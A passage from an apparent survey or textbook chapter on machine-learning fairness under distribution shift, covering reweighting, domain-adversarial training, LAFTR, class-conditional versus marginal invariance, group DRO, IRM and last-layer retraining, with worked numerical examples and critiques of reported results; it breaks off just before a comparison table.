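Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, start from the shift instead of a particular fault in the records. They first consider risk parity, which requires the same average error in every group. Suppose ordinary training gives a model that errs on 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, and the constraint gives one that errs on 18% of both. The constrained model is better in the target only if the majority's share there is below

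(30 − 18)/(30 − 10) = 0.6.

With groups of equal size, the constraint lowers the overall error from 20% to 18%. If the majority makes up 80% of the target, the constraint raises the overall error from 14% to 18%. If the constraint only raised the majority's error to 30% (levelling down), it could not lower the overall error under any mix of the groups.

Maity and colleagues also characterise when the constraint recovers the best model for the target. That model must itself satisfy the constraint, or constrained training cannot find it. Under risk parity, this condition is also sufficient for any change in group proportions. A model with the same error in every group has the same overall error whatever the group proportions, so the best such model for the source is also the best for the target.

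Under a constraint like equalized odds, the overall error depends on the mix of labels but not on which groups the labels belong to. The groups' shares of the positives and of the negatives can therefore change freely as long as the overall share of positives stays the same. If that share changes, recovery depends on whether the best model is still the best after the change. In the bank example, losing 300 good borrowers lowers the overall share of positives from 50% to 45%. The best classifier errs on a third of the positives and a third of the negatives, so rejecting everyone would beat it only if the share fell below a third.

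To test the theory, Maity and colleagues trained logistic regressions on COMPAS with the reductions algorithm, using either a tight or a loose limit on violations of equalized odds. They defined four groups by sex and race, and built a target population in which all four were equally common and the share of positives was unchanged. Averaged over 100 random splits, accuracy on this target was 65.2% with the tight limit and 63.4% with the loose one. On test data with the original mix of groups, the tight limit gave lower accuracy, 66.0% compared with 66.8%. The tight limit is therefore an improvement only if the balanced population is the right one to judge by. The experiment also treated the re-arrest labels as correct, so it did not test whether the constraint can correct for biased policing.

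### Correcting the mix before measuring the cost

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, object to using ordinary training as the baseline in such comparisons. A developer who knows the target's group proportions can weight the training data to match them, so a constraint that beats an unweighted model may only be making the same correction indirectly.

They illustrate this on the Adult dataset, using 1,000 training examples, 5% of them women, and a target population that was half women. Ordinary training was 74.8% accurate and training with a demographic parity penalty was 76.2% accurate, so the penalty appeared to add 1.4 points. But a reweighted model without the penalty reached 77.5%, 1.3 points more than the model with the penalty.

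The argument is sound, but these figures are weak evidence for it. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in Adult have high incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be about 79% accurate on this target, which is better than all three models. Ordinary training reached 82.3% accuracy in another of the paper's tests, which also used 1,000 examples but only 1% women.

Asiaee and Aryan also show that matching the target proportions exactly is not always best, because large weights on a few people make the model unstable. They recommend giving the minority a total weight of

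(1 − γ) × its share in the target + γ × its share in the sample,

where γ lies between 0 and 1. It should be larger when one group has few examples or when the two groups need similar models. In a simulation with 2,000 examples, the minority made up 10% of the sample and 50% of the target, and a weight of 30% worked best. Its average loss was 0.542, compared with 0.556 for full correction and 0.551 for none, although results varied between runs by more than these differences.

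Their advice assumes that each group's own distribution is intact, so it does not replace Blum and Stangl's constraint. In the bank example, restoring the smaller group to a quarter of the total would multiply all its records by 1.5. The group's promising applicants would still include more defaulters than good borrowers, so a model trained in the ordinary way would still reject them. Giving extra weight to the good borrowers alone would be a suitable baseline, and it would do as well as equal opportunity. The constraint is better when the bank doesn't know which mixture of missing and mislabelled records it has.

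### Individual fairness and domain adaptation

The constraints so far compare averages over groups. Individual fairness compares people directly. It requires, for every pair of people x and x′,

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × D(x, x′),

where D measures how different the two people are, d measures how different the model's predictions for them are, and L is a constant. Most of the moral content lies in D. For the occupation classifier that switched from "attorney" to "paralegal", Mukherjee and colleagues use a D that is close to zero when two biographies differ only in names and pronouns.

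Their theorem on adapting to new domains covers a model trained on labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. Training adds a penalty proportional to

Σ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²,

summed over all pairs from both domains, where K is large for similar people. A labelled biography of a male attorney then influences the prediction for a similar, unlabelled biography of a woman. The theorem limits the target error by a multiple of three quantities added together: the source error, the penalty on the trained model and the penalty on the true relation between features and outcome. The last is small only if similar people really do have similar outcomes. The target examples must also resemble some source examples, or the labels have no path by which to spread.

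Mukherjee and colleagues measured accuracy for whichever sex did worse in each occupation, then averaged it over occupations. This average rose from 77.9% with ordinary training to 80.2% with SenSeI, a method that penalises differences between predictions for similar inputs. Accuracy on the source, averaged over occupations, stayed at about 84%. But SenSeI does not use unlabelled target data. GLIF, the tested method that combines such data with the pairwise penalty, scored 77.6%, no better than ordinary training.

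On a dataset of online comments, SenSeI raised the share of harmless comments that the model correctly left unflagged, averaged over groups, from 79.4% to 83.5%. Part of this gain may have come from flagging fewer comments overall, since accuracy averaged over harmless and toxic comments fell from 80.7% to 79.1%.

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction, using men as one domain and women as the other. They assume that a person's features are

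X = MU + bA + noise,

where U stands for the relevant qualities, A is 1 for men and 0 for women, M is a matrix and b is the direction in which sex shifts the features. Suppose a linear map Φ gives ΦX the same distribution in both domains. Since U and the noise are distributed alike for men and women, the only possible difference is the shift Φb, which must be zero. A classifier that uses ΦX therefore ignores the direct effect of sex. The proof needs U to be independent of sex, an assumption much like equal base rates.

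Domain adaptation methods improved individual fairness only modestly in practice. With ordinary training, 94.2% of predicted occupations stayed the same when the researchers changed names and pronouns. The best of three domain adaptation methods raised this to 95.5%, and SenSeI raised it to 97.7%. For the comments, the corresponding figures were 62.1%, 65.4% and 77.3%.

One possible reason is that a neural network can match two distributions without treating similar individuals alike. Suppose ability is spread symmetrically around zero in both sexes, and the representation equals ability for men and minus ability for women. The two distributions are identical, yet a man and a woman of equal ability receive opposite scores. The linear theorem excludes this case because its map must treat ability the same way for both sexes. SenSeI works on similar inputs directly, but someone must first specify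 which inputs count as similar, whereas domain adaptation only needs the data to be divided into groups.

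## Adversarial training: from domain adaptation to fair representations

MinDiff measures the distance between two groups' scores with a fixed formula. Adversarial training replaces the formula with a second network, the adversary, which learns to tell the groups apart while the first network learns to prevent it. Engineers developed the method for domain adaptation, and fairness researchers adopted it with few changes.

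### How domain-adversarial training works

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) train a network on labelled examples from a source domain and unlabelled examples from a target domain. The network's encoder turns each input into a representation. Its label predictor uses the representation to predict the label, and its domain classifier, the adversary, uses it to predict whether the input came from the source or the target.

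Training works on one expression:

E = label loss on the source − λ × (domain loss on the source + domain loss on the target).

The encoder and the label predictor try to make E small. The domain classifier tries to make E large, which means making its own loss small. Every training step uses a batch of source and target examples in equal numbers. The two classifiers adjust their weights to predict better, and the encoder adjusts each of its weights θ by

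θ ← θ − μ (slope of the label loss − λ × slope of the domain loss),

where μ is the step size. Suppose that increasing some weight would raise the label loss at a rate of 0.3 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the bracket is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the weight falls and label prediction improves. With λ = 1, the bracket is −0.2, so the weight rises. The encoder then accepts worse label prediction in exchange for confusing the domain classifier.

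Standard software adds such slopes together and has no option to subtract one. Ganin and colleagues solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. It passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the slopes by −1 on their way back to the encoder. Developers can add this layer to almost any network. Ganin and colleagues also raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because the domain classifier's early guesses are mostly noise.

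The results varied widely between pairs of domains. When the source was handwritten digits and the target was the same digits blended into colour photographs, accuracy on the target rose from 52% to 77%, compared with 96% for a network trained on target labels. Accuracy rose from 87% to 91% when the source was computer-generated house numbers and the target was photographed ones. The method failed when the source was handwritten digits and the target was photographed house numbers, with accuracy staying at about 25%. In another test, a small network trained on Amazon reviews of one type of product judged whether reviews of another type were favourable. The adversary raised average accuracy over twelve pairs of product types from 76.1% to only 76.3%.

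### The bound behind the method

The method follows from a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2006. Leaving out two terms that shrink as the samples grow, it reads

target error ≤ source error + divergence + β.

A developer can measure the source error directly. The divergence is twice the largest difference between the two domains in how often a classifier of the chosen type predicts the positive class. The last term, β, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier of that type can achieve.

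The terms come from comparing the trained classifier h with h*, the classifier that achieves β. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their rate on the source plus the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus the divergence, plus the source and target errors of h*, which sum to β. This argument works only if the divergence also covers classifiers that detect where two others disagree, and later versions of the theorem define it that way.

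A developer can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to distinguish source data from target data. If its error rate is ε, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. Ganin and colleagues train the encoder to reduce this estimate.

The bound is too loose to certify a model. If the domain classifier is wrong 40% of the time, the divergence is 0.4, so the target error could be 40 percentage points above the source error even if β were zero. Measuring β requires target labels, and β depends on the representation. An encoder that removes the differences between domains may also remove information a classifier needs to predict the label.

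### From domains to groups

Richard Zemel and colleagues introduced learned fair representations in 2013, before domain-adversarial training existed. Their method describes each person by the probabilities of belonging to each of a few prototypes, which are learned points in feature space. Training makes the average probability of each prototype similar in both groups, while keeping enough information to reconstruct the features and predict the label. The method's own prediction is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so equal averages give both groups the same average prediction. A different classifier could still use the same probabilities to tell the groups apart.

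Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey (2016) instead used an adversary that guesses the group from the representation. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, developed this into LAFTR, a method for organisations that supply data to others and cannot control how it is used. A recipient may care only about accuracy, or may even want to discriminate. The supplier releases representations instead of raw data, and uses the adversary to simulate the worst-case recipient.

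LAFTR's training minimises a weighted sum of the label loss, the adversary's score and a reconstruction loss, which measures how badly a decoder recovers the original features. For demographic parity, the adversary's score is

share of group 0 it identifies + share of group 1 it identifies − 1.

The adversary's best possible score is the total variation distance between the groups' representations. As with edited features, this distance is an upper bound on the parity gap of every classifier that uses the representations. Suppose a buyer's classifier approves 60% of men and 30% of women. An adversary that guesses "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone rejected would correctly identify 60% of men and 70% of women. Its score would be 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3, which equals the classifier's parity gap. The best adversary scores at least this high, so the gap can't exceed its score. For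 equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, and training uses the sum of its scores among positives and among negatives.

Counting each group separately matters when one is small. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are women, and a pattern in the representation appears in 30% of the women and 4% of the men. The pattern then appears in 30 women and 36 men, so an adversary that maximises overall accuracy would ignore it and guess "man" every time. Under LAFTR's measure, guessing "woman" whenever the pattern appears scores 0.30 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.26, while always guessing "man" scores 0. Madras and colleagues show that the loss Edwards and Storkey used can also mislead an adversary when group sizes differ.

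### Does fairness transfer to new tasks?

To test this, Madras and colleagues used insurance claims and medical records of more than 60,000 patients. The sensitive attribute was age, split at 70. They trained an encoder with a decoder and an equalized-odds adversary, using a general index of illness as the label. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its representations to predict whether patients had filed claims for each of ten medical conditions. None of these conditions had been used to train the encoder.

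The equalized-odds gap is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates. Averaged over the ten conditions, it was 0.26 for classifiers trained on the raw data and 0.16 for those that used LAFTR. The error rate was only slightly higher with LAFTR. The paper reports an average relative improvement of about 20%, but its figures for the individual conditions imply about 40%. LAFTR had the smallest gap in seven of the ten conditions.

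Two of the comparison models had also been trained to be fair, one with a penalty on its predictions and the other with an adversary that received only the predictions and labels. Their representations gave average gaps of 0.23 and 0.25, hardly better than the raw data. A model can make fair predictions on one task while its representation keeps information that leads to unfair predictions on another.

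LAFTR did not remove that information completely either. A new network guessed the age group correctly for 76.1% of patients from LAFTR's representations and for about 78.5% from the others. Always guessing the larger group would have been correct for about 74% of patients.

Researchers still use adversaries in this way. Sha, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FAST-CAD*, train a system to diagnose stroke from video and sound. They treat twelve combinations of age, sex and posture as domains, and also minimise the error of the worst-off group. They restate Ben-David's bound as a limit on the difference between two groups' error rates. They report a 63% smaller fairness gap, but they trained and tested the system on computer-generated patients, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would perform on real ones.

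### What unequal base rates cost

Marginal invariance gives demographic parity, which has a minimum cost in errors when base rates differ. Suppose a classifier approves the same share q of both groups, and let p be one group's base rate. Every wrongful approval raises the number of approvals relative to the number of good borrowers by one, and every wrongful refusal lowers it by one. As shares of the group,

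q − p = wrongful approvals − wrongful refusals.

The group's error rate e is the sum of the two shares on the right, and a sum of two such shares is never smaller than their difference. So e ≥ |q − p|. For two groups with base rates p₀ and p₁,

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |q − p₀| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

The last step holds because the distance from p₀ to p₁ through q is at least the direct distance. In the bank example, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the two error rates must sum to at least 0.3. At q = 0.5 this minimum error is all in group 2, and at q = 0.2 it is all in group 1. If the bank allows a parity gap of g, the minimum drops to |p₀ − p₁| − g.

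The proof doesn't require the groups to be people, so it also applies to a source and a target domain. If an encoder makes the two domains indistinguishable, the source and target errors of any classifier that uses its representation must sum to at least the difference in base rates. For example, a bank that made no errors on a source where half of applicants repay would also approve half of the target applicants. If only a fifth of those in the target repay, the bank would be wrong about at least 30% of target applicants. The result also shows a weakness in Ben-David's bound. Because β is itself a sum of source and target errors, it rises to at least the difference in base rates as the divergence falls to zero.

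*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proved a more general version, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance d, which is 0 for identical distributions:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d between label distributions − d between representations)²,

provided the first distance is at least as large as the second. It is much weaker than the simple argument for yes-or-no labels. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and perfect invariance, it guarantees a total error of less than 4%. Experiments show the effect more clearly. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes tests on digit images in which target accuracy rose quickly at first and then fell, while source accuracy kept improving. The fall was greater when the label proportions differed more.

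Equal label proportions do not guarantee success. An encoder could place the source's good borrowers together with the target's defaulters, and the source's defaulters with the target's good borrowers. If half of each domain repays, the two distributions match perfectly, but a classifier that makes no errors on the source misclassifies everyone in the target. The 2019 bound is zero in this case, whereas a later bound in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) correctly gives a target error of 100%. Most fairness work has labels for both groups, so training penalises such a mix-up.

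### Aligning within each label

Both fields can avoid the conflict by aiming for class-conditional invariance instead, as LAFTR does with its equalized-odds adversary. The groups can then keep different proportions of good borrowers and defaulters.

In domain adaptation, the target labels are missing, so a developer must estimate their proportions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) does this from the classifier's own predictions. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 on the source, and approves 24% of target applicants. If both rates carry over, the target's base rate p satisfies

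0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.24,

so p = 0.2. The developer then weights the source examples to correct the label shift. The weighted source has the target's label proportions, so making the domains look alike no longer forces extra errors. The estimate is wrong if borrowers with the same label look different in the two domains, because the error rates then do not carry over.

### A comparison on seven tasks

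*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The tabular data were Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census, Taiwanese credit records and crime figures for US communities. The X-ray tasks were to detect oedema (fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart. The sensitive attribute was sex in most cases, race for COMPAS, and the Black share of each community's population for the crime data.

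To make base rates differ more, the researchers removed half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer of them. In the Dutch data, where the task is to predict a high-level occupation, this left base rates of 20% for women and 62% for men. They also tested the original base rates, equal base rates, and the base rates left by removing three quarters of those positives.

Their main method, fair normalizing flows, learns a reversible transformation for each group and brings the transformed distributions together without an adversary. The effect of such a transformation on probabilities can be calculated, so training can directly reduce the distance between these distributions. The researchers varied the strength of the constraint in 1,800 runs on tabular data. In another 60 runs on X-rays, they compared flows to both an MMD penalty and adversarial training.

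They then trained new classifiers, called probes, to recover the group from the finished representations. They tried logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three small neural networks, and reported whichever did best. The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive higher than a random negative. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the Dutch results.

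| | Ordinary training | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for occupation | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Precision gap | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| AUROC of probes for sex | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| AUROC of probes for sex, among people with the same label | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

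Marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap, but it made the model much less accurate and the error rates far less equal. This happened because the two groups had different base rates, so the flow could only give them the same overall distribution by making women and men with the same label look different. Probes could barely recover sex overall, but they could still recover it easily among people with the same label.

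On the other tabular datasets, marginal invariance lowered task AUROC by 0.07 to 0.18. It widened the equalized-odds gap on Adult, the credit data and the crime data, but narrowed it from 0.15 to 0.11 on COMPAS. On both X-ray tasks, it roughly halved the gap and lowered AUROC by only 0.01. Marginal invariance therefore need not worsen equalized odds in practice, especially when ordinary training produces a large gap and the constraint leaves some group information.

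Class-conditional invariance kept AUROC within 0.03 of ordinary training on every task and narrowed the equalized-odds gap on all but the crime data, which had only 400 test examples. These results need some caution because the paper's figures disagree. The main results give average equalized-odds gaps of 0.03 on the Dutch data and 0.08 on Adult, but a breakdown by training run gives gaps of 0.06 to 0.07 on Dutch and above 0.4 on Adult. The probes also recovered more group information within each label in that breakdown, so the breakdown may describe a weaker version of the method. The proofs do not depend on these figures.

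Parikh and colleagues also checked the lower bound on summed errors in 2,040 evaluations and found no violation. They could not have found one, because the bound holds arithmetically for any test sample.

A developer who cares about only one task can constrain the final score instead of the whole representation. On the Dutch data, giving men and women the same distribution of scores also removed the parity gap, but lowered AUROC only to 0.81, whereas constraining the whole representation lowered it to 0.71. Matching only the average scores of men and women with the same label made those averages equal but still left an equalized-odds gap of 0.05 to 0.08.

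### When base rates change

A group's representations are a mixture of those of its positives and its negatives, in proportions set by the base rate:

p(z | a) = pₐ × p(z | Y = 1, a) + (1 − pₐ) × p(z | Y = 0, a).

If the base rate changes but the distribution of features given group and label does not, class-conditional invariance still holds, because it depends only on the distribution of the representation within each group and label. Marginal invariance generally fails, since each group's overall distribution also depends on the proportion of people with each label.

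For example, suppose half of applicants in group 1 would repay a loan and a fifth in group 2 would. A bank could approve 35% of both groups by using a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in group 1, and rates of 0.95 and 0.2 in group 2. If group 2's base rate rises to 0.4, the bank approves 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 50% of that group with the same true and false positive rates, a 15-point gap. Parikh and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on equal base rates and tested on very unequal ones. With marginal invariance, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional invariance, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, but the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32, as it must when error rates stay equal and base rates diverge.

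The guarantee covers only this kind of change. If a new screening programme finds a disease earlier in women, women with a positive label will have milder symptoms than before, and the alignment may no longer hold.

### The cost for calibration

Class-conditional invariance is subject to the conflict with calibration that Kleinberg and colleagues proved. When base rates differ, the same score implies a higher chance of repayment in the group where more people repay, so a lender who reads the score as a probability will be wrong about at least one group.

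Marginal invariance harms calibration more than class-conditional invariance does. It makes the average score equal in both groups, so when their base rates differ, the errors in their average scores must differ by the same amount. On the Dutch data, the base rates differed by about 0.42 in training, and the gap in calibration error between the groups was 0.44 on the test data. On Adult, the gap was 0.02 with ordinary training, 0.15 with class-conditional invariance and 0.23 with marginal invariance.

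The conflict applies to full score distributions. Parikh and colleagues note that calibrated scores can still give equal error rates at a chosen threshold, which may be all a developer needs.

Class-conditional invariance can also hide medically useful differences. If men with a disease are more severely ill than women with it, an encoder that makes the two groups look alike must give the same representation to patients of different severity. A doctor could no longer use the representation to decide who needs treatment first.

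### Why a fooled adversary proves little

LAFTR's guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, but training uses only the adversary the developer built. Suppose the representation is a single number, always 0 for women and equally often −1 or 1 for men. A logistic regression adversary gives everyone a 50% chance of being a man, because the averages are the same. Yet anyone who ignores the minus sign can identify every man. An adversary can also fall behind during training, because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns.

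Parikh and colleagues ran into this problem with the X-rays. They first tried domain-adversarial training and its class-conditional version, with eight adversary strengths and five runs of each. Neither method removed the information about sex. In their tabulated results, new probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, even though the equalized-odds gap for oedema was only 0.03 with domain-adversarial training. A small fairness gap therefore does not prove invariance, because it can also occur when a model has become worse at diagnosis for everyone.

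In a smaller experiment with 51 configurations, one method used LEACE, a formula for erasing information that linear classifiers can read. Linear probes then scored near chance, but non-linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.83 or more. Another method added random noise to each patient's representation. It passed when the probe saw one noisy copy per patient but failed when it saw several, because averaging the copies cancels the noise. A third method brought the probes close to chance but lowered the AUROC for diagnosis from 0.84 to about 0.75. Each configuration was trained only once, so the experiment shows what can go wrong but does not rank the methods.

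Even a good adversary can give a misleading result if the developer tests it on the data that shaped the encoder. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, therefore set some data aside. They train an encoder on the rest, freeze it, and train a separate adversary to guess the group. They then measure the adversary's parity gap on the unused data and calculate an upper confidence limit for it. If the limit exceeds the gap the user allows, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

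Suppose the unused data contain 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the adversary gives a positive answer for 53% of the men and 47% of the women. The gap is 6 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points, so its upper limit is about 10.4 points. The representation fails if the user allows a gap of 10 points but passes if the user allows 12. In experiments on three datasets, six other methods either exceeded the permitted gap at least 10% of the time or predicted less well. But the guarantee still assumes that the adversary is the best possible one, because testing on unused data accounts for chance but can't reveal a pattern that the adversary was too simple to find.

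### The case for partial removal

Removing only some of the group information may still be useful. Parikh and colleagues suggest that adversarial methods may have helped in earlier studies because they failed to remove all of it. Networks often encode sex or race more strongly than prediction requires, and weakening that signal can discourage shortcuts without destroying information about the disease. The oedema results, from fair normalizing flows at different strengths, support this.

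| | Ordinary training | Marginal, medium strength | Marginal, high strength | Class-conditional, high strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for oedema | 0.839 | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.834 |
| AUROC of probes for sex | 0.978 | 0.631 | 0.623 | 0.596 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.147 | 0.070 | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.102 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Calibration gap | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.101 | 0.072 |

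At medium strength, marginal alignment cut the equalized-odds gap by four fifths with almost no loss in AUROC, but higher strengths widened the gap again. The results for an enlarged heart followed the same pattern. On the Dutch data, however, weak alignment barely changed the gap, and on Adult every strength widened it. A developer therefore has to choose the strength by testing the finished classifier on held-out data, and repeat the test for every new task. This removes much of the intended benefit of LAFTR, which was a representation that its supplier could check once and then release to anyone.

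Parikh and colleagues advise against marginal invariance unless base rates are nearly equal, but they make an exception for domain adaptation without target labels, where class-conditional alignment is harder. They also distinguish sex and race from nuisances such as the make of scanner, which usually gives a doctor no information about the disease. Whether removing a signal helps depends on why it is linked to the label, which cannot be determined with a probe.

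## Spurious correlations: bird photographs and their backgrounds

Researchers can build a dataset in which they know why a signal is linked to a label, which a probe cannot reveal. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) did this with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water, usually matching the bird's habitat. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups.

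| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly and get all 240 exceptions wrong. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, a network trained in the ordinary way had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.3% on waterbirds on land, its worst group. That group barely affects the average, which weights each group by its share of the training data, because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images.

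The bird problem has the same structure as the bank example. If the background is the sensitive attribute A and "waterbird" is the positive label, the base rate is 85% over water and 2% over land. Low accuracy on waterbirds over land is a low true positive rate for one value of A, which violates equal opportunity. Sagawa and colleagues also tested a demographic version with the celebrity portraits that Schrouff and colleagues later used. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A model trained in the ordinary way recognised blond hair with 94.8% accuracy on average, but 41.1% on the worst group.

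### Raising the weight of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest average loss of any group. With demographic groups, this is minimax fairness. The algorithm gives each group a weight q, and the weights sum to 1. At every step it updates them by

q ← q × exp(η × the group's loss),

divides them by their new sum, and adjusts the network to lower the weighted loss. The reductions algorithm sets its prices by the same kind of rule, with constraint violations in place of losses. The table shows two steps with invented losses and a step size η of 1, which is larger than developers would use.

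| | Starting weight | First loss | New weight | Second loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0.130 | 0.2 | 0.082 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.250 | 0.6 | 0.215 | 0.5 | 0.181 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.250 | 1.4 | 0.479 | 0.9 | 0.603 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.250 | 0.4 | 0.176 | 0.4 | 0.134 |

For waterbirds on land, the first update gives 0.25 × e^1.4 = 1.01. The four products sum to 2.12, so the new weight is 1.01/2.12 = 0.479. The network then improves on this group and gets slightly worse on landbirds on land. Waterbirds on land still have the highest loss, so their weight rises again, to 0.603. In ordinary training, this group's 56 images would have a combined weight of 0.012.

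Levelling down doesn't improve this objective, because making a better-off group worse never lowers the highest loss. Better-off groups can still lose accuracy when the network can't improve the worst-off group without making them worse.

Group DRO, like fixed weights, has little effect on a network that fits every training image. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with the usual settings, group DRO and ordinary training had the same worst-group accuracy on the portraits, 41.1%. Group DRO did much better when they prevented a perfect fit by making the penalty on large network weights 10,000 times stronger than usual, reaching 84.6% on the worst group in Waterbirds. Ordinary training under the same penalty fell to 21.3%, because the network could no longer fit every image and fit the common images at the expense of the rare ones.

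Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's number of training images and C is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for the group of 56 as for the group of 3,498. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. In a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on the worst group, and fixed weights reached 88.0%.

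### Looking for a relation that stays the same

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts from a similar problem. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a network may classify the landscape and fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. That difference is a clue that the link between cows and grass is not stable, but it is lost when the photographs are pooled.

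Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the countries apart as environments. It looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. For the usual losses, this means that

E[Y | representation = h, environment = e]

is the same for every e, which is sufficiency with environments in place of groups.

Searching for such a representation directly is too hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty. They multiply the model's output f by a number w, fixed at 1, and calculate the slope of each environment's loss with respect to w. If the slope is not zero, rescaling the output would improve predictions in that environment, so the model is not optimal there. Training minimises the sum over environments of

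loss of f + λ × (slope of the loss of w × f at w = 1)².

Suppose cows have the label 1, camels have −1, and the loss is the squared error. One rule outputs 0.7 for grass and −0.7 for sand. The landscape matches the animal in 80% of pictures in the first country and 90% in the second. Another rule outputs 0.5 if the animal's shape looks like a cow's and −0.5 if it looks like a camel's, and this identifies the animal correctly in 75% of pictures in both countries.

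| | Landscape rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the first country | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Loss in the second country | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Slopes | 0.14 and −0.14 | 0 and 0 |
| Total with λ = 0 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| Total with λ = 20 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

Ordinary training produces the landscape rule, but adding a strong enough penalty produces the shape rule instead. In a third country where the landscape matches the animal only 10% of the time, the landscape rule would be right for 10% of pictures and the shape rule for 75%.

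Minimising the higher of the two countries' losses would not help, because 0.65 is less than 0.75. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that robust optimisation over environments amounts to minimising a weighted average of their losses. They also object to marginal invariance, because the true cause of the label may be more common in some environments.

IRM therefore needs environments in which the unwanted link varies in strength. If a developer used the two backgrounds as environments, a score that used the background could satisfy IRM's condition, because waterbirds are more common over water in the data. For the same reason, requiring sufficiency across the sexes does not stop a model from using sex. Group DRO works on Waterbirds because its groups combine bird and background, so waterbirds on land form their own group.

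### Retraining only the last layer

The methods described so far change how the whole network is trained. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this is often unnecessary. They trained networks in the ordinary way on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained on the usual version, where 95% of birds match their background, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal test images and 93.7% on grey ones. When every bird in the training data matched its background, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in the final decision.

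Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer with a logistic regression, fitted to the network's features on held-out images with equal numbers from each group. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so each fit uses 133 images from each of the four groups, or 532 in total. The method averages ten fits on different random selections. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

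LAFTR tries to remove group information from the representation, whereas this method leaves the information there and trains a new last layer to rely on it less. That may be enough for a developer with a single task, but it doesn't protect a supplier who releases the representation to others.

The method works only if the features still describe the bird. All the Waterbirds networks were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which probably helped. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) points out that a network can discard important attributes before its last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *HSFM* (2026) still keeps the features frozen and adapts only the prediction head, on the grounds that the fault often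 lies in the decision rule.

### The correspondence between the two fields

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel) lists methods from both fields by the statistic each method equalises or optimises. In the table below, "group" means a demographic group in fairness and an environment in domain generalisation.

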